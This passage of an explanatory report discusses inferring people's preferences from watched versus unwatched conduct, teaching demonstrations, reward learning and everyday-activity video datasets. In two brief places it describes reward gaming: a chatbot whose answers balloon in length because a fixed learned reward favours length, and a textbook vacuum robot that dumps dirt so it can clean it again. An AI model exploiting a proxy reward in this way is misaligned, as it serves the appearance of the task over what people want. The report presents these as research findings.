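Economists and psychologists have often made this comparison by studying generosity, because they can change who learns about a gift without changing what it costs. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with about 788,000 participants. In some experiments, people paid into a shared pot while the other players could see their name, photograph and contribution. In others, the only sign of an audience was a picture of watching eyes. About three-quarters of the studies assigned people to conditions at random.

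Being observed had a small positive correlation (0.141) with generous or cooperative behaviour. A standard but rough conversion puts this at about 0.5 in log-odds, which would raise someone's rate of giving from 50 to about 63 per cent. The r of 2 invented for the kitchen example is about four times that log-odds figure.

Studies outside the laboratory had a smaller correlation, 0.077, or about 0.3 in log-odds. The largest effect, 0.352, came from 12 studies in which onlookers only watched, in one case from directly behind the participants. The effect was also larger when people's choices could influence how others treated them later, and when they played repeatedly. Both conditions apply to a vlogger with regular viewers. But these features often occurred together, and when Bradley and colleagues analysed them jointly, only repetition still made a clear difference.

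The average is a poor guide to any new case because the results varied so much that the true correlation in another setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.5. *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) tested one such setting with real observers in the room. Participants chose repeatedly between finishing the session sooner and wasting less energy from a bank of LED lights, and the researchers found no support for an effect of being observed. The study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results, and publication didn't depend on an exciting finding. Saving electricity took participants extra time, whereas many of the earlier experiments measured generosity that required little sacrifice. Wiping a counter also takes little effort, unlike scrubbing an oven.

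### Private likes on X

A platform sometimes changes the audience for all its users at once. On 12 June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) changed likes so that only a post's author could see who had liked it. If people had been holding back because others could see their likes, likes for embarrassing or divisive posts should have risen.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, compared 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before liker identities were hidden to four weeks after. The risky accounts belonged to politicians, political influencers, sex workers on the subscription site OnlyFans, and people whom a civil rights organisation lists as extremists. Actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers were the comparison group, so that anything affecting likes across the whole site would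 cancel out. Likes for the risky accounts rose by about 1 per cent relative to the others, with a 95 per cent range from −2.3 to +4.4 per cent. Reposts stayed public, and relative to reposts of the same risky posts, likes fell by about 1 per cent.

The design is sound, but the researchers slightly overstate the result by calling it a true null effect. They had set 1 per cent as the smallest change that would matter, and the range of their estimate is wider than that. In two of the weeks before the change, likes were 4 to 5 per cent higher relative to reposts than in the baseline week, so a real effect of that size would be hard to spot.

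Even so, the result puts a useful limit on r. Liking a given post is rare, and for rare acts a small fractional change in frequency nearly equals the change in log-odds. The public part of the audience therefore changed the log-odds of a risky like by about 0.01, and probably by no more than about 0.04, averaged over everyone who likes such posts.

Survey respondents expected a bigger change than the platform data showed. Chuai and colleagues asked 203 American users to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various subjects if their likes were public or private. The average for abortion rose from 35.5 with public likes to 40.3 with private ones, and for immigration from 38.6 to 43.7, but it hardly changed for art. If the abortion figures are read as percentages, the rise is about 0.2 in log-odds, nearly five times the upper end of the range from the platform data.

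Several explanations could reconcile the two results. People may overestimate how much an audience affects them. Almost half of the respondents first heard of the change from the survey, so many users may have behaved as if their likes were still public. A small number of very active accounts, some of them automated, produce a large share of all likes and could hide a change among ordinary users. Chuai and colleagues also suggest that people may already have used a second account for posts they didn't want others to connect with them.

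The post's author can still see every like, so this experiment compares a large audience with a single viewer. Someone who likes a politician's post partly to please the politician had the same motive before and after the change. A researcher who labels footage as unwatched because no strangers saw it also treats one viewer as no audience, and the estimate of r then leaves out that viewer's contribution.

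### A model of Golden Balls

Contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* played for money in front of an audience. If both contestants choose to split, each gets half the jackpot. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of what a person watching this game thinks the contestants want, including how the money and the audience might both affect a single choice.

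They began with an anonymous version, in which the value of a choice is

w_m · f(money − expected winnings) − w_a · f(ahead) − w_d · f(behind)

averaged over what the other contestant might do, according to how likely the player thinks each choice is. "Ahead" is how much more the player ends up with than the other person, and "behind" is how much less. The weights, each between 0 and 1, say how much the player cares about money, dislikes taking an unfair share and dislikes losing out to somebody else. The function f is a kind of logarithm, so that each extra thousand dollars counts for less. Players then choose by the same rule as the woman in the kitchen.

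The public version adds three terms for reputation:

− W_m · f(ŵ_m · pot) + W_a · f(ŵ_a · pot) + W_d · f(ŵ_d · pot)

Here ŵ_m, ŵ_a and ŵ_d are an observer's estimates of the player's private weights after seeing the choice. The capital letters measure how much the player wants to look uninterested in money, fair, and hard to exploit. The simulated player computes the estimates by imagining a viewer who reasons backwards from the choice using the anonymous model. Reputation matters more when the jackpot is bigger. This is close to Bénabou and Tirole's account of public-spirited acts, but specific enough to run on a computer.

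A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the model can and can't separate. It counts the jackpot as 1 and leaves out f and the expected winnings. A player thinks her opponent is equally likely to split or steal. She gives a weight of 1 to money, 0.4 to not taking an unfair share and 0.2 to not losing out. Splitting is worth 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 to her and stealing is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so in private she would rather steal. If splitting on television is worth 0.3 more to her reputation than stealing, she prefers to split, by 0.15.

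Another player doesn't care about reputation, but her weight for taking an unfair share is 1. Splitting is again worth 0.15 to her and stealing 0, so she too prefers splitting by 0.15. The two players behave identically on television. In the anonymous game, the first would usually steal and the second would usually split, so watching them play it would distinguish them.

Houlihan and colleagues didn't have that second observation. Their model starts with a spread of guesses about the weights, based on what people had said about players' motives, and updates it after seeing one choice. How it separates fairness from the wish to look fair therefore depends heavily on those guesses.

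The model recovers the audience's opinion of a player's motives. Houlihan and colleagues showed online participants invented scenarios in which a player split or stole, and asked them to rate the player's motives. The model's ratings were much like theirs. In both sets of ratings, splitting was a sign that a player cared less about money and more about fairness, and also that the player wanted to seem fair. The researchers say they didn't test whether any of these opinions were true of the players.

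They also used the model to predict which of 20 emotions observers would expect a player to feel once both choices were known. For players with a photograph and a short description, it scored 0.854 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.762 when they removed the model's ability to learn about motives from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when they kept only money. But that last version dropped both fairness and reputation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reputation terms contributed.

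The most useful part of this work for inferring actual goals is the pairing of an anonymous game with a public one that has the same private weights. A researcher could estimate those weights from anonymous choices, hold them fixed, and then estimate the weights on reputation from public choices. This would extend the subtraction at the start of this section from one motive to several.

### A separate reward for each audience

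Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, present a method for training chatbots that learns one reward function for each of two audiences from example answers. The "audience" is the adult or child who will read the chatbot's reply. Despite the title, the language model GPT-5.1 wrote the examples in the main experiments. The researchers never compare watched with unwatched conduct, so their results aren't evidence about the audience motives of people on video.

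Their design does show how a learned reward can favor an incidental feature. They train a simple classifier to tell the example answers from the chatbot's own, using eight named features such as helpfulness and length, and then reward the chatbot for answers that look like the examples. When they left the classifier unchanged during training, longer answers scored better, and the chatbot's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (fragments of words). Updating the classifier as the chatbot changed kept the average near 650. If a researcher trained one reward on videos for strangers and another on family videos, each could likewise come to depend on lighting or tripods. The difference between the two rewards would then reflect how people film as well as what they want.

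### How much credit viewers give

Researchers often rely on annotators to say what a person in a video was trying to do, and those annotators may themselves adjust for the presence of an audience. In the 14 experiments of *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023), most of the 9,360 participants read about a woman who had done several good deeds either in public or in private. They rated her virtue at 72 out of 100 when others knew about the deeds and at 82 when nobody did. The discount was larger for generosity (from 84 to 71) than for impartiality (from 80 to 73), perhaps because people expect everyone to be fair and so are less likely to see fairness as showing off.

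A statistical analysis attributed most of the discount to participants' belief that the public benefactor had less principled motives, and about 13 per cent to their belief that she wanted a better reputation. Participants also thought she was more likely to be setting an example, which slightly raised their opinion of her.

Two of the experiments included a version that didn't say whether anybody knew about the generous woman's deeds. Participants rated her about as highly in this version as when her deeds were private, and several points lower when they were public. So people took the audience into account when it was mentioned, and otherwise treated the deeds as private.

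An annotator who sees a trimmed clip of a hand wiping a counter, without the greeting to viewers, will probably do the same. An annotator who knows that the clip comes from a popular channel may already have lowered their rating of how much the woman cares about cleaning, and a researcher who then subtracts r from that label will correct for the audience twice. The researcher should therefore tell all annotators the same thing about the audience. The experiments used written stories and measured opinions of character, so they don't show how large the allowance would be for housework on video.

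### The dispute over which preferences count

Once v and r are separate, someone has to choose which one a machine should learn. Many people would readily choose v, because what a person does unwatched shows what she wants when nobody is pressuring her. Democracies use secret ballots for a similar reason, since people whose employers can see their votes may vote as their employers want. If the woman leaves the pan to soak whenever she is alone, a robot in her kitchen that scrubs it at once serves her viewers instead of her.

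But people sometimes behave better by their own standards when somebody is watching. A nurse who skips hand cleaning on a busy night probably doesn't think dirty hands are harmless, and the paediatricians who prescribed fewer useless antibiotics while being recorded were following their own profession's advice. On this view, v reflects tiredness and bad habits as well as wishes, and how people behave when watched is closer to what they would endorse on reflection.

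Choices people make without an audience can also contradict one another. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied customers of an online DVD rental service. Customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, longer than "want" films, such as action movies. When they rented a "should" film before a "want" film, they were more likely to return them in the opposite order. They seem to have picked the documentary for a future evening, then preferred the action film when the evening came.

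This can happen without an audience, and subtracting r would not remove it. The woman might similarly decide on Sunday to clean the oven on Thursday, then on Thursday wipe the counter and go to bed instead. Both choices are private, so a researcher who wants to learn her private preference still has to say which one counts.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why more data of the same kind doesn't settle the matter. In their model of online media, each user has an impulsive side, which keeps watching whatever is tempting, and a deliberate side, which cares whether the time was well spent. A platform sees only how long people watch. Even a platform that wanted to serve its users couldn't tell from that alone whether they valued a long session or regretted it. An unnoticed kitchen camera has the same limitation, because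 its footage doesn't show whether someone left a task undone because she was too tired or because she didn't care.

The argument for watched conduct also has a weakness, because the audience's standard may not be the vlogger's own. The Tanzanian doctors who ordered fewer tests in front of a colleague seem to have been following their own judgement, but a vlogger who arranges lemons because viewers like them is following the viewers' taste. Both can produce the same statistical difference between watched and unwatched conduct.

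Her reason for filming for an audience is a clue to her private aims. If she started the channel to make herself keep the kitchen clean, she wanted the thorough cleaning and found it hard to do alone. If she would stop filming as soon as the income stopped, the cleaning looks more like work. The researcher can also ask her, though she may shape her answer for the person asking.

A further objection to dropping r is that wanting other people's esteem is a preference like any other. If she enjoys having guests admire her kitchen, a robot that ignored this would leave out something she cares about. But esteem depends on somebody seeing the result. On an ordinary evening nobody will see the oven, so scrubbing it would win her no approval and would keep her from using the kitchen. With v at −1 and r at +2, the robot should therefore do the quick wipe when she is alone and the thorough clean before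 guests arrive, if the guests' opinion matters to her as much as her viewers' does.

That is a good reason to learn both numbers and to make the reward depend on who will see the result. Adding r permanently to the value of a clean counter would make the robot clean for an audience even when there is none. Some of the approval may also be for her effort, in which case she would get less of it than the footage suggests if a robot did the scrubbing.

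### Matching the target to the use

Different uses call for different targets, and for some of them neither watched nor unwatched conduct is enough.

| Use | What to learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A robot doing housework on ordinary days | v, from unwatched conduct | It learns tired habits that she would like to change |
| A robot preparing for guests | v + r, with r for those guests | Online viewers may have different tastes from her friends |
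| Help with a habit she wants to change | What she plans in advance or says on reflection | Plans can be unrealistic, and answers can aim to impress |
| Tasks where other people bear the harm, such as cleaning hands in a hospital | The written standard, with watched conduct as examples | Staff may satisfy the auditor without protecting the patient |
| Predicting what people will post | Watched conduct as it appears online | Somebody later reuses the model as a guide to what people want |
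| Physical skills, such as wringing out a cloth | Either kind of conduct | Editing may remove difficult steps |

In the hospital case, the nurse's preferences are the wrong target, because the patient is the one who catches the infection. Staff in the São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands on about 40 per cent of occasions when no auditor was present, so a machine that learned faithfully from their unwatched conduct would learn to skip hand cleaning most of the time.

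For ordinary goals at home, v is the better starting point, because most of what a household robot does will go unseen and its owner has to live with the result. It should only be a starting point, though. If the owner skips something on unwatched evenings that she says she means to do, the robot should ask before treating the omission as her wish. She may well answer a question about the oven differently on a Thursday night than on a Sunday.

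## Recognising demonstrations made to teach

When the woman teaches her nephew to clean a kitchen, she slows down, keeps to a strict order and shows him the underside of the tap. A researcher who removed whatever differs from how she cleans alone would lose the most useful part of the footage. Alone, she would finish sooner, but someone working efficiently has no reason to make her aims clear, so her actions often fit several aims equally well.

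In the earlier sections, r mostly stood for approval, which draws her towards whatever viewers like. If she wants to be understood, she will tend instead to choose actions that distinguish her actual goal from others a viewer might have in mind. Her performance can then be better evidence than what she does unwatched, at least about the goal she is teaching.

### Doing, observing and showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model this kind of teaching in three steps. They begin with a person who is only doing a task. At each point she follows the usual choice rule, so the probability of her whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Next comes an observer who assumes that she is only doing the task and reasons backwards from her path. If every goal seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief is

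P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) / sum of P(path | each possible goal)

Finally there is a teacher, who imagines that observer and chooses a path according to what the observer would conclude from it:

P(path | goal, showing) = P(goal | path)^α / sum of P(goal | each possible path)^α

The number α measures how strongly she favours informative paths. At 0 she picks at random, at 1 she picks each path with probability proportional to the belief it would produce, and at very high values she always picks the clearest one.

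*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. Suppose that someone who may walk on the grass uses each route half the time, and that someone who may not walk on it always keeps to the pavement. An observer who sees a person on the grass knows that it is allowed, while one who sees her on the pavement puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. A teacher who knows that the grass is allowed therefore chooses between leaving the observer with a probability of 1 and leaving him with one third. She walks on the grass 75 per cent of the time if α is 1, 90 per cent if it is 2, and more than 99 per cent if it is 5. If she weren't teaching, she would take the pavement half the time and leave the observer in doubt.

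This version of the model ignores what teaching costs the teacher. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, add the cost by giving each action its ordinary reward plus

κ × (observer's belief in the true goal afterwards − belief in it before)

where κ (kappa) is how much the person cares about teaching. In the grass example, the observer starts at 0.5. Walking on the grass raises the belief to 1 and walking on the pavement lowers it to one third, a difference of about 0.67. If the grass is wet and crossing it costs her 1, she will still tend to cross it when κ is above 1.5. This term is an r, since she would not cross wet grass alone, but it favours only actions that bring the observer closer to the truth.

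The same reasoning applies to cooking. Ho and colleagues describe a teacher who, while showing a beginner how to prepare chicken, makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat. This signals that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients, which a beginner might not learn from watching an experienced cook make dinner.

### Two experiments with coloured grids

To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. The analysis of the first covered 59 people, who moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone who moved right first could be heading for either, but someone who moved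 up first was clearly not heading for the corner.

Anyone who watched to the end would see which goal the person reached, so a clear route was hardly necessary. Even so, people demonstrating the task took the clearer route on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The demonstrators still took the less clear route about four times in ten.

For the goal in the corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups. But people who were showing swerved on the way there more often (0.83 trials on average, against 0.26 in the other group), perhaps so that they could visibly turn towards it. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It suggests that when people teach, they add movements the model doesn't predict.

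The second experiment, with 58 people in the analysis, was about what to avoid on the way to a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gave eight possible sets of rewards. The researchers told all participants which colours were safe, and told one group that another person would watch their moves and then have to cross a different grid. People in the other group took efficient routes. Those who expected to be watched went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups won about as many points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. Extra steps in a kitchen take time, so someone teaching there would probably repeat them less.

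Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everybody was just doing the task. Even so, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. However, the researchers did not allow coloured tiles to have positive rewards, so a loop over orange tiles could count as evidence that orange was safe but not that the person liked it. Without that restriction, liking orange would have been an obvious explanation for walking over it repeatedly.

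In the 2018 study, the researchers showed the 464 recorded paths from this experiment to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who had been teaching. Telling viewers that the person was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, but it raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as seeing a path made to teach did (3.3). This gain in confidence did not detectably depend on whether the path really came from a teacher. Believing that someone is teaching can therefore make viewers more confident without making them much more accurate.

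### Giving up a little reward to be understood

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a matching result when they asked how a person should behave if a robot will later act on what it learns from her. In their framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. In their example, the person can make two items in total, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

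Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she strongly prefers them and would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In general, making one of each gives a total of 51 and making two staples gives 92 × (1 − θ), so one of each is better for her whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same argument, it stops being better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. Without the robot, one of each would be as good as her other choices only if θ were exactly 0.5.

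A researcher who assumed that she was acting for herself would see one of each and conclude that she was exactly indifferent between them. That conclusion is slightly wrong, but it still leads the robot to do what she wants.

The researchers also simulated a person who steers a robot around a map while it learns which places she values. An expert who acts only for herself goes straight to the best place and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the others. An instructive demonstrator visits the other good places too. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations, even though its algorithm assumed the demonstrator was acting only for herself. No people took part, so this shows that teaching helps, while the experiments by Ho and colleagues show that people do teach.

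### Slowing down for infants and children

Parents have to teach children who can't yet follow an explanation. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a parent who shows a child how to tie a shoe by moving slowly, exaggerating the movements, pausing, and repeating the important steps. This helps the child tell the essential steps from the incidental ones. Psychologists call such movements infant-directed action, by analogy with the way adults change their speech for babies.

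*Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009) describes how 39 mothers showed their infants six objects. Three of the objects needed a series of actions in the right order to produce an obvious result, and the other three had no such order. The mothers were more likely to repeat a whole series of actions with the objects that needed one. Such a repetition is therefore evidence that the steps belong together, rather than that the mother wanted to perform the series twice.

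*Infant-Directed Speech Facilitates Action Learning* (2020) reports that how mothers spoke predicted how well their infants learned an action, even after accounting for the mothers' movements.

 

Older children also respond to signs that somebody means to teach them. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which an adult tidying up put a magnetic block on some paperclips. The adult did this apparently by accident, on purpose without comment, or after saying "Look, watch this". Four-year-olds who heard those words later explored similar blocks more than the others did. Without the words, whether the action looked deliberate or accidental made no detectable difference. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern. For video, this suggests keeping the moments when somebody addresses the viewer. The VLOG dataset's filters removed clips of people talking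 to the camera, and probably many signs of teaching as a result.

### Assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator

A learner that allows for teaching can draw stronger conclusions, but only if the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan compare a literal learner, which assumes the person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes she is choosing her actions to inform a literal learner.

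In the grass example, suppose the grass is allowed and somebody who isn't teaching happens to take the pavement. The literal learner puts the probability that the grass is allowed at one third, which is correct on that evidence. The pedagogic learner assumes that she is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed. With α at 5, it puts the probability at 0.4 per cent, so a robot using it would have little reason to ask whether the grass is allowed. If the person is teaching and the learner is literal, the learner still puts the probability at one third after she keeps to the pavement, so it is less sure than it should be that the grass is forbidden.

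Milli and Dragan prove that a literal learner who mistakes a teacher for someone simply acting does at least as well as a pedagogic learner who makes the opposite mistake, provided that the person and the learner share the same payoff. The literal learner is by definition the best interpreter of someone who is simply acting, so the pedagogic learner can't do better than the literal learner with that person. A teacher adapts to the literal learner, so the literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is simply acting.

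Milli and Dragan checked this against the paths from the second grid experiment. The literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group better than the ordinary model, whereas the ordinary model fit 89.7 per cent of the other group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70 per cent of the time, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

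Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a mixture of the two models of people. The mixture predicted people's moves much better, but the learner inferred the rewards no more accurately. A model can improve its predictions by capturing habits unrelated to the goal.

This is good evidence for starting with a literal reading, but both learners in the test chose among the same eight sets of rewards, in which a coloured tile was worth 0 or −2. As in the earlier test, neither could conclude that somebody walked in circles because she enjoyed it. A literal learner trained on video usually could, because its possible rewards aren't restricted in this way.

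### Reading a how-to video

The maker of a how-to video wants viewers to learn the job, and usually also wants them to keep watching. None of these experiments used how-to videos, so applying their results here takes some judgement. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't apply directly, because a creator can profit from viewers who learn nothing, and because she adapts her teaching to people, not to a machine.

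The difference between human viewers and machines can matter a good deal. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies learners with their own limits or preferences, such as a vegetarian whose teacher demonstrates roast chicken. In one example, the best policy is to collect stars, worth 1.0 each, but the learner has to avoid certain squares near them. If it copies the teacher as closely as it can, it does worse than if the teacher had shown it how to collect plus signs, worth 0.9 each. Similarly, a creator may show a way of wringing out a cloth that suits human wrists but is wrong for a robot with a two-fingered gripper.

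Emphasis is still evidence of what a creator means to teach, though weaker evidence than it would be in a private lesson. Suppose that one step in three is essential, and that a creator lingers on 60 per cent of the essential steps and, because they look good, on 20 per cent of the others. A step she lingers on then has a 60 per cent chance of being essential. If a second creator independently lingers on the same step, the probability rises to about 82 per cent, and with a third to about 93 per cent. However, creators copy one another, so three videos may provide little more evidence than one.

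Mistakes that the demonstrator points out are especially useful. When the woman says that a scouring pad will scratch the hob, she gives an option she rejected and her reason, which ordinary footage almost never shows. The researcher has to keep the narration matched to the picture, because a learner that sees only the picture may take an acted mistake for a way of doing the job. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that teaching through language suffers more than demonstration when teacher and learner perceive things differently, but that demonstration is less likely to convey nuance. This is a reason to use the narration for warnings and exceptions, and to check it against the picture.

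Omissions should count for very little as evidence of a creator's goals. A pedagogic learner assumes that a missing step was left out to teach something, just as it assumed the person stayed off the grass to teach something. But a creator may leave out turning off the hob because every viewer knows to do it, or because the shot was dull.

Detours and loops cause the opposite problem, because a literal learner takes them for goals. Suppose the woman wipes an already clean chopping board one time in ten when she is alone (log-odds −2.2), but seven times in ten in her video (log-odds +0.85), to make a point about raw meat. The learner then concludes that wiping a clean board is worth doing for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook example of the behaviour such a reward produces, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning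 it up again.

| Part of the video | How to read it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A step she slows down for and explains | As teaching that the step matters | Concluding that she prefers to work slowly |
| A series of steps she repeats in the same order | As teaching that the steps belong together | Concluding that the job needs doing twice |
| A mistake she names or acts out | As teaching what to avoid, with her words attached | Copying the mistake |
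| A step she leaves out | As almost no evidence | Concluding that the step is unnecessary |
| Going back over a finished surface | At most as emphasis | Rewarding the repetition itself |
| A detour for a joke, a gadget or a sponsor | Not as teaching | Treating the detour as part of the job |

If the researcher already knows what the job is meant to achieve, the restriction that Ho and colleagues used is a simple safeguard against loops. It lets the algorithm give a positive reward only for finishing the job, while every earlier step gets a zero or negative reward. If the goal is unknown, this restriction could rule out the right answer, so the researcher needs footage of the same job done by someone who isn't teaching, to see whether the loops disappear.

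Researchers also need such footage to learn what the teacher herself wants. In the second grid experiment, the demonstrators' own points depended on the rewards they were teaching, so their private goals matched their lesson. The woman's lesson for her nephew follows a café's standards. It can show that cleaning a tap includes the underside, but a researcher would have to watch her on ordinary evenings to find out whether she cleans the underside at home.

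## Commissioning footage of everyday activity

A researcher who can't find footage of people's ordinary evenings can ask them to record some. Commissioning can capture activities that nobody uploads, because the researcher decides what people film and how often. But every instruction also gives them a reason for acting that they didn't have before. The researcher has to choose the script, setting, pay, recording length, rules for accepting recordings and terms of consent, and each choice affects what the footage can show about people's goals.

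### How much to script

Searches of YouTube seldom turn up ordinary activities, so Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) paid people to act them out for *Hollywood in Homes*. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for money. Each writer saw the name of a room, five objects and five actions, and wrote a short paragraph about ordinary life at home using two of the objects and two of the actions. Workers then filmed themselves acting out these paragraphs in their own homes, in videos of about 30 seconds. The resulting dataset, Charades, has 9,848 videos of 267 people.

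Sigurdsson and colleagues argue that the order of actions in the Charades videos reflects human behaviour, since the writers were imagining boring, realistic scenes. The order is better evidence of what the writers think people do. The researchers also drew up the lists of objects and actions from 549 film scripts, and a computer selected from them at random. They note that words occur fairly evenly in the dataset, whereas in the world a few things are common and most are rare. How often people in Charades sweep the floor is therefore very weak evidence of how much anybody wants a clean floor.

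Yoshikawa, Lin and Takeuchi (2018), in *STAIR Actions*, gave their workers even less guidance. For about half of their 102,462 clips, they sent a worker the name of an action, such as "leaving the room", and asked for a five- or six-second video of it. They call these clips "more or less staged performances", with the action always in the centre of the picture and an obvious beginning and end. Many clips show the same person repeating the same action. Someone who leaves a room several times to film the action is not trying to get somewhere else. The 100 categories also include being angry and crying, and a person who films these on request need not feel the emotion they show.

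Their requirement that workers place a paper sign reading "Stair Lab" in the scene is worth copying. The sign was meant to prove that workers hadn't taken the clip from a film, and anyone who later comes across the clip can also see from it that the clip was made to order.

Footage can show a person's preferences only among the options that her instructions left open. If a collector tells a woman to close the boot of her car, she can choose only how she moves. If he tells her to go shopping, she can also choose whether to put her bags in the boot or on the back seat, and whether to lock the car. If he tells her nothing, she can also stay at home.

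In *Out the Window* (2019), Castañón, Shnidman and colleagues used this idea to collect video for security research. Workers leaned a phone against an upstairs window overlooking a yard or driveway, went outside and acted out one of 11 scenarios, such as going to the grocery store. The researchers wanted examples of 17 activities, including opening a car door and loading a vehicle, but didn't point these out to the workers. They reasoned that people who know which action matters will attend to it and perform it unnaturally. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The result they report is how well a classifier trained on the videos recognised activities in other footage. Some scenarios also come close to naming the action, such as "Loading a bike into the trunk".

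*MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) offers more direct evidence on detailed scripts. The researchers directed about 100 people, including professional actors, for three weeks at a training site in Indiana to make realistic security video of 37 kinds of activity. When they scripted each person's actions to an exact time and place, the details overwhelmed the actors, who concentrated on hitting every mark and looked less natural. Giving a card to the leader of each squad of five to eight people, and letting the leader assign the roles, worked better. In a pilot, some activities, such as opening doors, happened often enough without direction, so the researchers scripted fewer of them. They didn't measure naturalness, but their judgement carries some weight because they had tried both methods.

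Other collectors have worked without scripts. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), Damen, Doughty and colleagues asked 32 volunteers in four cities to wear a head-mounted camera every time they used their own kitchens for three days, recording from just before they went in until just before they left. The researchers argue that people following instructions do one step after another, while people acting on their own wash a few dishes in the middle of cooking, search for things, stop to think and change their minds. The resulting dataset, EPIC-KITCHENS, contains 55 hours of footage. Recording every visit also limits the selection bias that arises when people choose which visits to film, provided that nobody skips the dull ones.

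Damen and colleagues had the volunteers watch their videos afterwards and describe aloud what they had been doing, along with one sentence on the overall goal or activity of each session. They chose this order so that nobody would be thinking about labels while cooking. The volunteers mentioned opening things more often than closing them, and the researchers' explanation is that by the time people close something, their attention has already moved to the next goal. Such omissions are useful for studying goals because they suggest which actions a person considers worth mentioning. However, the descriptions were still made for an audience, more so than the cooking was.

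Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (*Ego4D*, 2021) describe their approach as a compromise between directing people and giving them no guidance. To cover a wide range of daily life, they recruited people with different routines, including bakers, carpenters and mechanics. Most of the 931 participants chose their own activities while wearing a camera for one to ten hours at a time. At five sites, the researchers asked people to take part in social activities such as games. Apart from those sessions, the researchers' needs affected who took part more than what participants did, which is much less damaging to the footage as evidence of people's goals.

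### Whose kitchen it is

When the woman cleans her own kitchen, she clears the breakfast corner because she will need it in the morning. Someone cleaning a laboratory kitchen won't use it the next day, so much of the reason for doing housework disappears.

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer et al., 2026) combines 1,362 hours of egocentric video that university laboratories and companies recorded to train robots. The laboratories contributed 75 of those hours, covering six tasks that people did in a workspace of about 40 by 60 centimetres. In one task, a person repeatedly puts an object into a container and tips it out for 40 seconds. In another, a person folds a T-shirt that starts each time in a random heap. A researcher who took the first task at face value would conclude that the person has no preference about whether the object is inside the container or outside it.

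Recording people at their jobs restores a purpose to the activity. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who wore a phone on their heads while they laid bricks, sewed clothes, repaired engines or cut hair. Hub Labs, the San Francisco company that collected the video, asked each person to record a named task without a script, using their own tools. *EgoLive* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, describes 1,680 hours from home services, shops and pharmacies. "Recruited operators" recorded most of it, and the term could mean either shop staff or people hired to do tasks in a shop.

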